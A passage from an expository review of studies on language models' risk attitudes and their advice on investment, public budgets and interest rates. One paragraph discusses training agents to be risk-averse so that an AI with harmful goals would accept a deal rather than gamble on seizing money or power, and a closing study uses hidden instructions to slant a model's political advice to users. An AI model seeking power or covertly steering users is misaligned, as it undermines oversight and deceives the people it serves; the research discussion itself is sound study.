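The researchers then tested whether the score predicted the company's capital spending two quarters later, after allowing for its current spending and other characteristics. The table gives the 2024 figures. A t-statistic above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much more a company spent, relative to the average, when its score was one standard deviation higher.

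| Version | Mean score | t-statistic | Extra capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.124 | 1.71 | 0.8% |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 3.94 | 2.3% |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 4.18 | 2.3% |
| Honest | 0.009 | 2.80 | 1.6% |
| All three | 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.5% |

Training the model on a single principle lowered its scores but made them better predictors. After training on all three principles, the scores had no predictive power. Ouyang and colleagues call the second effect over-alignment, which leads the model to underestimate companies' investment plans.

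The version trained on all three principles gave at least half of the calls a score of exactly zero. This suggests that it was not pessimistic, since a pessimistic forecaster would have predicted cuts and this version mostly answered "no change" or "no information". Its forecasts failed because they barely varied. The gains from milder training were also small in practice, since the regression explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever score it used. All the calls took place years before Mistral's release, so recall could have contributed to any version's success.

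The experiment shows that a bank can't assume a model's forecasts will stay the same after it fine-tunes the model's manner. It doesn't show that a model's risk attitude causes its forecasts, because the training changed both at once.

### From one small model to a general claim

The 2025 version extends the training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. Across these four models and Mistral, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in ethics scores reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. They collected 500 answers per model, but the estimate relates changes in risk-taking to changes in ethics scores, and there is only one such pair of changes per model. Mistral's ethics score nearly doubled. GPT-4o already answered about 94% of the ethics questions correctly, so its score could not rise by 10%.

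The basic comparison is also between a tuned model and an untuned one, but any short, intensive round of training might disturb a small model's answers about money. A version trained on the same amount of neutral material, such as cookery questions, would show how much of the shift comes from the ethical content. The word "risk" in the training material can't explain the shift, because training on the helpfulness and honesty questions, which don't contain the word, still made Mistral more cautious.

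Commercial models have had far more alignment training than 178 questions can provide, and they don't behave like the most heavily tuned Mistral. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only mildly risk-averse in the portfolio choices described earlier, and GPT-5.2's advice would put households about 65% into shares. The evidence therefore doesn't support the paper's warning that aligned models could cause severe underinvestment across the economy. Its warning about updates is better founded, because a company may adapt its procedures to one model's level of caution, which the developer could then change in an unannounced update.

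### Training a model to match a person

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tried to train models to match a given person's risk attitude. They had one model write 400 descriptions of imaginary investors, evenly divided by sex and age, and used them to train two others, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The method has three steps. First, a model reads each description and labels the person risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Second, the researchers pair a statement that fits the label with one that doesn't. For a risk-seeking person, the fitting statement might say that bold bets are thrilling, and the other that safe options are better. Third, they apply direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the fitting statement *p* more likely and the other statement *n* less likely. The method minimises

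Loss = −log S(*c*[log(π(*p*)/π₀(*p*)) − log(π(*n*)/π₀(*n*))])

Here π is a statement's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and *c* sets how strongly the comparison counts. S(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *p* becomes more probable relative to *n* than it was under the original model.

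To test the result, Liu and colleagues had the models choose between gambles and sure sums on behalf of new imaginary people. They fitted the choices to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^α and a loss of *x* has the value −λ*x*^γ. A λ above 1 usually means that losses weigh more than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of λ for people was 2.25.

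Before training, Llama gave less weight to losses when choosing for people described as cautious about both gains and losses (λ = 0.32) than for people described as bold about both (λ = 0.42), the reverse of what the descriptions implied. Training corrected the order, with λ rising to 0.55 for the cautious group and falling to 0.16 for the bold group. OLMo moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.03 for both groups to 1.09 for the cautious group and 0.98 for the bold group. A general knowledge test showed no loss of ability in either model.

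The fitted values remained far from human ones. Under Llama's values after training, a cautious person would consider a $100 loss only a little over a third as bad as a $100 gain is good. One of the cautious descriptions was an accountant who prefers government bonds, and no adviser should use these values to invest her savings. The parameter for gains hardly changed in either model.

The labels are also a problem because they came from a model, not from real investors. When the researchers tested this labelling step, Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. Studies of people find that women are somewhat more cautious on average, but the two groups overlap heavily. Training on such labels could teach a model to recommend bonds to women regardless of their preferences. A firm using this method would need to base the labels on its clients' own answers.

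### Prompts compared with training

More recent models are easier to steer with a prompt than Mistral was. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested two models from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They wrote "constitutions" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, for example that the model is risk-averse about the money and computing power it controls. They either put a constitution in a model's system prompt or trained the model to behave as if it were always there. During training, the model answered open-ended questions without the constitution in its prompt. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored each token of the answer, and the training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

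With the constitution in the prompt, all four models became risk-averse to a similar degree. On standard questions with a menu of options, training worked almost as well as the prompt for the two Gemma models but much less well for the Qwen models. However, the best trained Qwen models outperformed the prompted versions when the researchers changed the format, for instance by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or hiding the decision inside a longer task. These trained models made the intended choice about 90% and 95% of the time.

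As a side effect, training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model became more cautious than intended, erring towards caution on every question where an agent with the target attitude would be nearly indifferent to the gamble. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually weakened the effect.

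A prompt suits an adviser with many clients because the adviser can state each client's attitude to risk in it, and a supervisor can read it. But it has no effect if a program omits it. The effect of training lasts and can be precise. Buchanan and Foster, for example, fine-tuned a model to a chosen degree of risk aversion. Training makes more sense for a bank that applies one policy to a narrow, repeated decision, but the bank would have to retest the model's attitude to risk and its forecasts after each round.

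### Whose attitude to risk should count

Personal investment advice should reflect the client's attitude to risk. European Union rules known as MiFID II require advisers to ask about clients' risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, and to recommend investments that fit both. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, also lists risk tolerance among the facts that determine whether a recommendation is suitable. Tolerance and ability can conflict, as when a client is eager to gamble with money she needs for rent. A model would miss this conflict if it only followed her stated risk tolerance or applied its own default.

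#### Public projects

A government spends on behalf of millions of people who differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that it should often ignore risk and choose the project with the highest expected value. Suppose a project's net return has a standard deviation of σ and *n* taxpayers share it equally. Each of them bears a risk of σ/*n*. The cost of a small risk to one person is about half of *A* times its variance, where *A* is the coefficient of risk aversion divided by income. Adding this up over all taxpayers gives

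Total cost of risk ≈ *n* × ½*A*(σ/*n*)² = *A*σ²/(2*n*)

The total cost of the risk falls as more taxpayers share it. For example, a project might have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the people who share it might each have an income of $50,000 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3, so that *A* is 0.00006. The risk would cost them about $3 million in total if 1,000 people shared the project, and about $3,000 if a million did. On this argument, a model that advises a finance ministry should be almost risk-neutral. If it were as cautious as a household adviser, it would reject worthwhile projects.

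The result depends on the project's return being unrelated to taxpayers' other income. A toll road earns most in a boom, when people are already well off. The total cost of such a project also includes *A* times the covariance between its return and a typical taxpayer's income, and this term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. For the same reason, projects that pay off in bad times, such as relief for the unemployed, can be worth more than their expected return.

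Another objection is that a government can't divide every risk among its taxpayers. Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1973 that an environmental harm such as polluted air may affect each person in full, however many people there are. Other harms fall on a few people. In the shelter example, a city can spread the cost of empty places over all its taxpayers, but a person left without a place bears the whole harm. The city can therefore be nearly neutral about variation in its spending and still give heavy weight to each missing place. An instruction to "be cautious" doesn't specify whether the model should avoid variation in spending or missing places.

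#### Policies with uncertain effects

William Brainard gave a different reason for caution in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose a central bank wants to change inflation by *y*\*, and a change of *P* in its interest rate changes inflation by *aP* plus a random shock. If the bank knows *a*, it should set *P* to *y*\*/*a*. The random shock makes no difference to this choice, because the bank can't influence it. But if *a* is itself uncertain, with mean *ā* and standard deviation *s*, a larger policy change also creates more uncertainty about the result. A bank that wants to minimise the expected squared miss should then choose

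*P* = *āy*\*/(*ā*² + *s*²)

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one percentage point, and each point it adds to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the effect were certain, the bank would raise the rate by 2 points. Because the effect is uncertain, the bank should raise the rate by only 1.6 points.

This caution depends on the forecast of the policy's effect, so a general preference for safe portfolios is a poor substitute for it. The rule can also reverse. Brainard noted that a correlation between the policy's effect and the random shocks can justify a stronger response. Ulf Söderström found in 2002 that a central bank uncertain about how long inflation will persist should react more strongly, since a weak response could let inflation become entrenched. An official would do better to ask a model for the policy's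 likely effect and its uncertainty, then calculate the size of the response separately, rather than ask for a "prudent" policy.

#### Agents with resources of their own

Dhoot and colleagues want risk-averse models for a different purpose, which they take from Thornley and MacAskill (2026). An AI agent with harmful goals might gamble on seizing a great deal of money or power. If it is very risk-averse, it should prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people, so people could afford to make a deal with it. The training target is the utility function

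*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*Ax*)

with *A* set at 0.01 per dollar, about 170 times the taxpayer's value in the public-project example. Such an agent values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38. It values a coin toss for $10,000 at about $69, and a coin toss for $1 million at the same $69.

The design is meant to produce that ceiling when the money belongs to the agent, but the same ceiling would be disastrous for a client's pension. An agent that invests for others needs one attitude to risk for its own resources and another for theirs. In the Gemma models, the trained caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about a user's money. The weaker transfer is welcome, but a firm using such an agent would still have to check that none of this extreme caution affects its clients' portfolios.

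## What models recommend when given a public budget

People who share a public budget disagree about what it should pay for, and no market price or official statistic will later show whether the money was divided correctly. Officials have used language models in real grant decisions, but researchers can't rerun those decisions under controlled conditions. They have instead given models imaginary budgets and compared the models' allocations with actual spending, health data or residents' votes. In a related simulation, models take the place of the committee that sets US interest rates.

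An allocation is wrong if it breaks a stated rule, rests on false figures, or does worse than an available alternative on every aim the decision-maker has. These errors come from bad forecasts or calculations. An allocation is contested if people who agree on the facts would still choose differently because they disagree about the loss function, meaning how to weigh the aims or the people affected. In the shelter example, funding 134 places because an official unknowingly added a second safety margin is wrong. Funding 117 places rather than 100 is contested, because the choice depends on whether a missing place is four times as bad as an empty one.

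### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (*Social Policy of Large Language Models*, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide two national social budgets, $390 billion for Spain and $1.20 trillion for Germany. The prompt described each country's main problems and asked what percentage to give each of 72 categories in twelve areas, with a short justification for each. Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 allocations.

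The models' budgets differed most visibly on pensions. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the budget on average, DeepSeek 16.4% and GPT-4o 7.9%. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is about $69 billion a year. The American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek produced the most similar budgets (a correlation of 0.99 for Spain), so country of origin did not explain the differences.

Repeated answers were more consistent for some models, countries and spending areas than for others. Claude gave pensions between 24% and 26% of the budget in all six of its answers for Spain, but between 15% and 26% in its answers for Germany. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, while Claude gave the largest share to pensions in Spain and to health in Germany.

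These differences are too large to need a significance test, and the published tests are doubtful. The Mann–Whitney U statistic counts the pairs of runs in which one model's figure exceeds the other's. With six runs per model there are only 36 pairs, so U cannot exceed 36, but the paper reports a U of 555 for Spanish pensions. The tests therefore seem to treat every sub-category as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence.

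#### Actual spending as a yardstick

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared the budgets with approximate actual spending and concluded that the models neglect pensions and favour housing and employment. They suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions. The table also compares the budgets with an even split of the money over the 72 categories. Where the paper reports the countries separately, the table uses the model averages for Spain. The German averages the paper gives are similar.

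| Area | Actual spending | Average of the four models | Even split over 72 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

Housing had seven categories on the form and pensions only five. In four of the five areas, the models' average is closer to an even split than to actual spending, so the form may explain much of the pattern. The prompt could also have contributed by mentioning Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, and Germany's housing shortages. A test with different categories and no description of problems would help separate these explanations from the effect of training data.

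The actual figures also leave out areas such as education, justice and the environment, which the models had to fund from the same total. If we count only the five areas in the table, the models' share for health rises to 31%, against 32% in actual spending, so the models no longer appear to neglect health. Their share for pensions is still much lower than in actual spending, at 26% against 49%.

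Even a correct comparison with actual spending would not show that an allocation is bad, because a budget that copied last year's would score perfectly, and many people think Spain should spend more on housing. Spain's public pensions cost about 12.6% of national income, nearly half of the budget in the prompt, and GPT-4o's allocation would cover only about a sixth of that cost. If the planner has to honour existing pension rights, this budget is wrong. If parliament is free to change them, the budget is open to debate, though very few people would support it. The prompt stated neither condition, so the test cannot distinguish a model that didn't know what pensions cost from one that would cut them.

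### Lead tests for children

In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models to distribute 1,000 blood lead tests for children among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, and to do the same for New York and Washington. They used ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 in two modes each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one. In these modes, a model searches many sources or works through a problem in steps before it answers. They asked for a ranking based on the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of raised lead levels per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents with public health coverage.

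The researchers identified three high-risk neighbourhoods in each city and counted how many of the nine each model ranked in its top three. ChatGPT found six in its deep research mode and five in its agent mode. Claude found five with extended thinking and three with deep research, and Gemini found two. These scores are well above what random picks would achieve. Longer run times did not reliably improve the results. ChatGPT's agent mode took 23 minutes on average, while Claude with extended thinking got the same score in under three. None of the five model and mode combinations put West Englewood in its top three for Chicago, although the neighbourhood has one of the city's highest rates of raised lead levels.

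The score does not reflect how many kits each place gets. In New York, ChatGPT's deep research mode gave 425 kits to its top three neighbourhoods, while its agent mode gave them 110. The paper reports only one allocation per mode and city, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

#### The cost of a wrong ranking in Washington

In Washington, ZIP code 20011 has almost twice the rate of raised lead levels of the next highest ZIP code. The other two high-risk ZIP codes are 20020 and 20002, while 20032 and 20019 are below the city average. To see what would be lost by following the models' rankings, suppose the rate is 40 per 1,000 tests in 20011, 20 in 20020 and 20002, and 10 in the remaining ZIP codes the models chose. These rates are hypothetical but follow the reported order.

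| Model and mode | Three top areas (kits) | Children found per 100 of these kits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 20020 (180), 20011 (180), 20002 (140) | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 20020 (110), 20011 (107), 20019 (85) | 2.4 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 20011 (120), 20020 (100), 20032 (100) | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 20032 (255), 20019 (250), 20002 (150) | 1.2 |
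| Claude 4.5, deep research | 20032 (150), 20019 (150), 20010 (100) | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, Gemini's 655 kits would find about eight children with raised lead levels, or 1.2 per 100 kits. The best allocation finds nearly three times as many children per kit as the worst. If the city sent 20011 the 250 kits that Gemini gave to 20019, it could expect to find 10 children rather than two or three. If the rate in 20019 were 15 per 1,000, those kits would find about four children there. The calculation also assumes that untested children have the same rate as tested ones and that families use all the kits.

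The models made some clear factual mistakes. Afane and colleagues found that they often cited old figures when the same sources had newer ones, and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving any data. But the prompt didn't specify how to weight the four indicators the models had to combine. More than 40% of residents in ZIP codes 20032 and 20019 have public health coverage, compared with 30% in 20011, so a planner who cares most about families with poor access to care could favour those two areas without making a factual error.

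The researchers' own ranking also depends on weights. Their priority score gives the rate of raised lead levels a weight of one half and derives the other weights from how closely public coverage tracks lead levels in each city. The paper's text and its algorithm compute the weight on coverage differently, giving about 0.2 or 0.4 for Washington. Washington is still a fair test because its three target areas also have the highest measured lead rates in the city before any weighting. A cleaner experiment would give the models the correct figures and the weights, so that any remaining errors would be errors of calculation.

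### Projects chosen by residents

Some cities, including Amsterdam and Warsaw, use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects and the city funds a selection within a fixed budget. The votes show what residents want, which supplies the value judgement that the previous two tests left open. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked three open-weight models to make the selection: Llama 3.1 70B, Nvidia's version of it, and Qwen2.5 72B. The test used 24 past votes by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

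The researchers compared the models with a simple program that divides each project's vote total by its cost, then funds the projects with the highest ratios until no more fit in the budget. They tried three prompts, ran each test three times, and presented the voters' preferences in three ways. The table shows averages across models and prompts.

| What the model received | Votes for its projects, relative to the program's | Answers that kept the rules |
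|---|---|---|
| Numerical votes | 67% | 80% |
| Votes described in words | 70% | 75% |
| No votes, only voters' age, sex and education | 68% | 72% |

An answer followed the rules if it stayed within the budget and used the required format. Different values can't explain some of the failures. In one case, Llama listed five projects that cost about $816,000, against a budget of $500,000. In its explanation, it noted the overspending and cut the list to three, but its final answer still contained all five. In another case, it stopped after spending $137,000, while the program spent $481,400. When there was an added rule that some projects exclude each other, 68% to 78% of answers followed the rules with numerical votes, and 38% to 68% did without votes.

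Damle and Faltings conclude that models can infer what residents want from text or from basic facts about them. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o wrote the text descriptions by translating the numerical votes, so they were much tidier than letters from real residents. The best result with numerical votes (90%, from Qwen) was also higher than the best with descriptions (84%, from Llama). The score without votes is harder to interpret. If the models did as well without the votes as with them, they may have made little use of the votes. A planner can also collect many votes without knowing anyone's preferences by filling the budget with cheap projects.

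The models' guesses at how individual people voted overlapped with the real votes by 49% to 73%, counting only the most popular three quarters of projects. Random guesses would also overlap considerably.

Someone still has to decide how to add up the votes, and that decision is a value judgment. Suppose 50 residents want parks and 25 want a library, and all the projects cost the same. A rule that maximises total votes can spend the whole budget on parks every year, while a rule that gives each group a proportionate share would sometimes fund the library. Choosing projects that get 70% as many votes as the program's selection is therefore a mistake only if the city has decided to maximise total votes. If it has, the program chooses better than these models did, and a model would be useful only for turning residents' letters into votes for the program to count.

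### A simulated interest-rate committee

An interest-rate decision trades inflation against unemployment, though it allocates no money, and a model's choice can be compared with a real committee's. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve officials who set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Each simulated member was a language model with a profile based on a real official's biography and speeches. The members received economic data and news, stated a preferred rate, debated and voted.

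For the July 2025 meeting, the simulated committee settled on an average rate of 4.42% over about 100 runs, with no dissent. That rate was within the 4.25% to 4.50% range that the real committee kept, but a forecast of no change would also have been right. In the real vote, however, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for lower rates, which George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes as the first double dissent of that kind since 1993. The simulation's news and market data ran to 31 July, a day after the real committee announced its decision, so the test was not a clean forecast.

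The lack of dissent came from the voting rule. Under the published formula, an ordinary member could dissent only if her preferred rate was well over half a percentage point from the decision, and no member's average preference was more than about 0.22 points away.

#### Political pressure and new data

Kazinnik and Sinclair then simulated White House pressure for lower rates. The average decision fell to 4.38%, and the simulated Waller dissented in 88% of runs. Much of this followed from the set-up, in which they lowered the chair's proposal by 0.1 points, cut its weight in the decision from 30% to 10%, shifted the preferences of likely successors towards lower rates, and made it easier for those members to dissent. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how real officials respond to pressure.

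They also added the weak employment report of 1 August 2025, which showed only 73,000 new jobs in July and cut 258,000 jobs from the figures for the previous two months. With both the pressure and the new data, the average decision fell to 4.30%, still within the existing range.

A later version, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), compares political pressure on the chair alone with pressure on every member in a simulated July 2026 meeting, with five runs for each condition. The president demands a rate one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair knew of the demand and proposed that rate, the other members voted it down and the outcome hardly changed (3.80% against 3.81%). When every member knew, the rate fell by a further 0.10 points. A public demand for a rate one point higher raised it by 0.12 points. The members' preferences therefore moved about a tenth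 of the way towards the demand in either direction. This may reflect how officials respond to pressure, or only that language models drift towards a number in their prompt.

#### Accuracy over 218 meetings

The 2026 version also tests the simulation on every meeting from February 2000 to June 2026. The errors in the table are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Taylor rule is a standard formula for setting the interest rate based on inflation and the state of the economy.

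| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a rate change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Same initial opinions, no debate | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Forecast of no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The simulation correctly identified interest rate rises, cuts and holds in 91% of meetings. Debate did not make it more accurate, but it did make members agree more. When the researchers removed parts of the discussion, dissent rose by about 40%. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the real interest rate and previous statement. Holm-Hadulla of the European Central Bank notes in his *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026) that an earlier version was much less accurate when tested without these resets.

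GPT-4o, the model behind the simulation, could state the rate change from memory for 97% of the meetings, so the simulation's accuracy could come from recall. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that it doesn't. Nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings whose rate change GPT-4o could recall correctly, and its average error was similar before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff (8.2 and 9.1 basis points).

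The second comparison looks weaker against a forecast of no change. Over the 22 meetings after the cutoff, the Federal Reserve lowered its rate by 175 basis points in total and never raised it, so a forecast of no change would have missed by an average of 8.0 basis points. The same calculation gives about 13 for the meetings before the cutoff. The simulation therefore lost its advantage over this simple benchmark once the model could no longer have read about the outcome. Twenty-two meetings, most of which left the rate unchanged, cannot prove that memory was the cause, but the results show no sign of forecasting skill. In April 2026, the researchers recorded forecasts of a cut that month and a rise in June, but the committee left the rate unchanged at both meetings.

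#### Matching the committee and being right

These tests measure how well the simulation predicts the committee's decisions, which may have been bad ones. In January 2022, the simulation raised the rate to 0.42%, while the real committee left it near zero shortly before starting to raise rates to fight the inflation surge. This difference is scored as one of the simulation's larger errors, though some economists would say the simulation had the better policy.

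Another experiment in the 2026 version comes closest to isolating a contested choice. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated four meetings in which unemployment rose to 5.4% while inflation stayed above 3%, changing only the committee's members. With the actual members from mid-2026, the simulated committee ended with an interest rate of 2.96%. Replacing four of the twelve with past officials known for putting inflation first raised the final rate to 4.06%, while replacing four with officials known for putting employment first lowered it to 2.38%. All three committees had the same data, so the gap of nearly 1.7 points between the highest and lowest rates does not come from different facts.

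The simulated members' disagreement may still come partly from different forecasts. An official can favour a high rate because she minds inflation more than unemployment, or because she expects inflation to last, and the members' profiles mix these preferences and expectations. Holm-Hadulla adds that real officials read different sources, which gives them different expectations as well as different preferences. To separate the two, the researchers could ask each simulated member to forecast inflation and unemployment at each possible rate before voting. Members who gave the same forecasts but voted differently would be disagreeing about values.

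## Experiments with people who receive a model's advice

A person usually sees a model's recommendation before any money moves, so an investor can ignore it and a mayor can rewrite it. Choukhmane and colleagues assumed in their simulations that people follow the advice exactly, but its real effect also depends on how much of it people act on. The researchers cite surveys which found that around half of adults in the United States and Britain use language models for financial guidance. In experiments, people seldom adopt a recommendation in full, but they often fail to tell a good one from a bad one.

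### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to limited attention, because people with several things to watch stop checking the one that a machine seems to be handling. The review found the bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. In medicine, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computerised decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

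The opposite error is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. They found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants deferred no more to an algorithm's prediction than to the same prediction from a human expert.

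A single habit can produce both errors. Suppose a person and a model each estimate next year's inflation, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. If the person's typical error is *s*ₚ and the model's is *s*ₘ, the most accurate combination gives the model's estimate the weight

*w* = *s*ₚ² / (*s*ₚ² + *s*ₘ²)

If the model's typical error is half the person's, its estimate should get a weight of 80%, and if it is twice the person's, 20%. A person with a typical error of 2 points who always averages her estimate with the model's will typically be off by about 1.1 points if the model's typical error is 1 point, slightly worse than if she had copied the model. If the model's typical error is 4 points, she will typically be off by about 2.2 points, worse than if she had ignored it.

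*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that the weight people give an algorithm's forecast depends only weakly on how informative it is compared with their own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone were more accurate than the system, and to worsen results when the system was more accurate.

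### Pension savers

Choi and colleagues measured how much a model's attitude to risk influences the people it advises. In spring 2024 they recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which the saver bears the investment risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, volatility and risk grades. A bonus depended on the portfolio's performance.

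Participants then saw one of two randomly assigned recommendations and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio, concentrated in products with high returns and high risk. GPT-4o had produced a more cautious and diversified one from the same table. Participants knew only that the recommendation came from an AI system.

Each saver was randomly assigned a cautious or an aggressive model's recommendation and could not see that another model would have advised something else. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. For example, if the cautious model had recommended putting 20% into risky products and the aggressive one 60%, the two groups' shares in risky products would have ended about 15 percentage points apart. The aggressive advice raised both expected return and risk, but it made no detectable difference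 to the Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of risk.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards it, covering about half the distance on average. Participants whose original portfolio was less efficient than the recommended one had the most to gain from the advice. They made larger revisions, but did not end up significantly nearer to the recommendation. Some participants wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the recommended one on both return and risk. They revised as much as others, but less of the change was in the recommended direction. These last two patterns are correlations, and the researchers asked about beliefs only after the decision.

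Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have revised without any. It also cannot show what people would do with their own savings, because the balances were hypothetical. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to measuring real behaviour. Its participants, in the United States, Britain and India, divide a hypothetical sum between fictional funds before and after talking to a model. They can then choose to consult a professional adviser about applying the same strategy to their own finances.

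### Forecasters with a good or a poor assistant

To test whether people correct a model's errors, an experiment can give some of them a model that makes more errors. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues did this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) with 991 people, who forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023 about five weeks ahead. A randomly chosen group consulted GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another group consulted the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

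Participants with GPT-4 Turbo had a lower average error than the control group, by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the poor one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. Despite these similar averages, the results for single questions suggest that people did not filter out the bad advice. The table first gives the forecast each assistant made when the researchers asked it directly, as a deviation from the outcome. The other columns give the participants' average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

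| Question | Good assistant's forecast | Poor assistant's forecast | Control group's error | Error with good assistant | Error with poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
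| AI papers on a research website | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The poor assistant's users did much worse than the good assistant's users on the questions it got most wrong, which were about migrants and AI papers. On the exchange rate question, they did worse than people who had received no forecast. The poor assistant probably helped on other questions because people didn't know the rough size of the answer. For example, few people know roughly how many commercial flights there are in a day, so even a forecast that is 46% too high can keep them from being wrong by a factor of ten. An economist forecasting inflation already knows the rough size of the answer, so a poor assistant would help her less and could still do just as much harm to her forecast.

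The Bitcoin question strongly affected the overall result. Many participants seem to have confused the network's speed with the price of a bitcoin, and the poor assistant's very high forecasts happened to move its users' answers closer to the correct value. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. However, Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude the question, so this result needs a new test.

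A committee might care more about the group's median forecast than about its members' individual errors. With all six questions included, the poor assistant's users had the most accurate medians. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the medians was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant may have prevented wild guesses, which have little effect on a median, while moving the median away from the correct answer.

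In a test published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to colleagues before forecasting again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues. The test covered only one volatile share, and the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate if Nvidia's price had risen more. But the shift towards optimism fits the results of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), in which Chen, Green and colleagues found that the models' own forecasts of share returns extended recent trends too far and were too optimistic.

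### A slanted adviser on a public budget

A model can also influence the value judgements people make in a public budget. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, act as a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants proposed a division, discussed it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then submitted a final one. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

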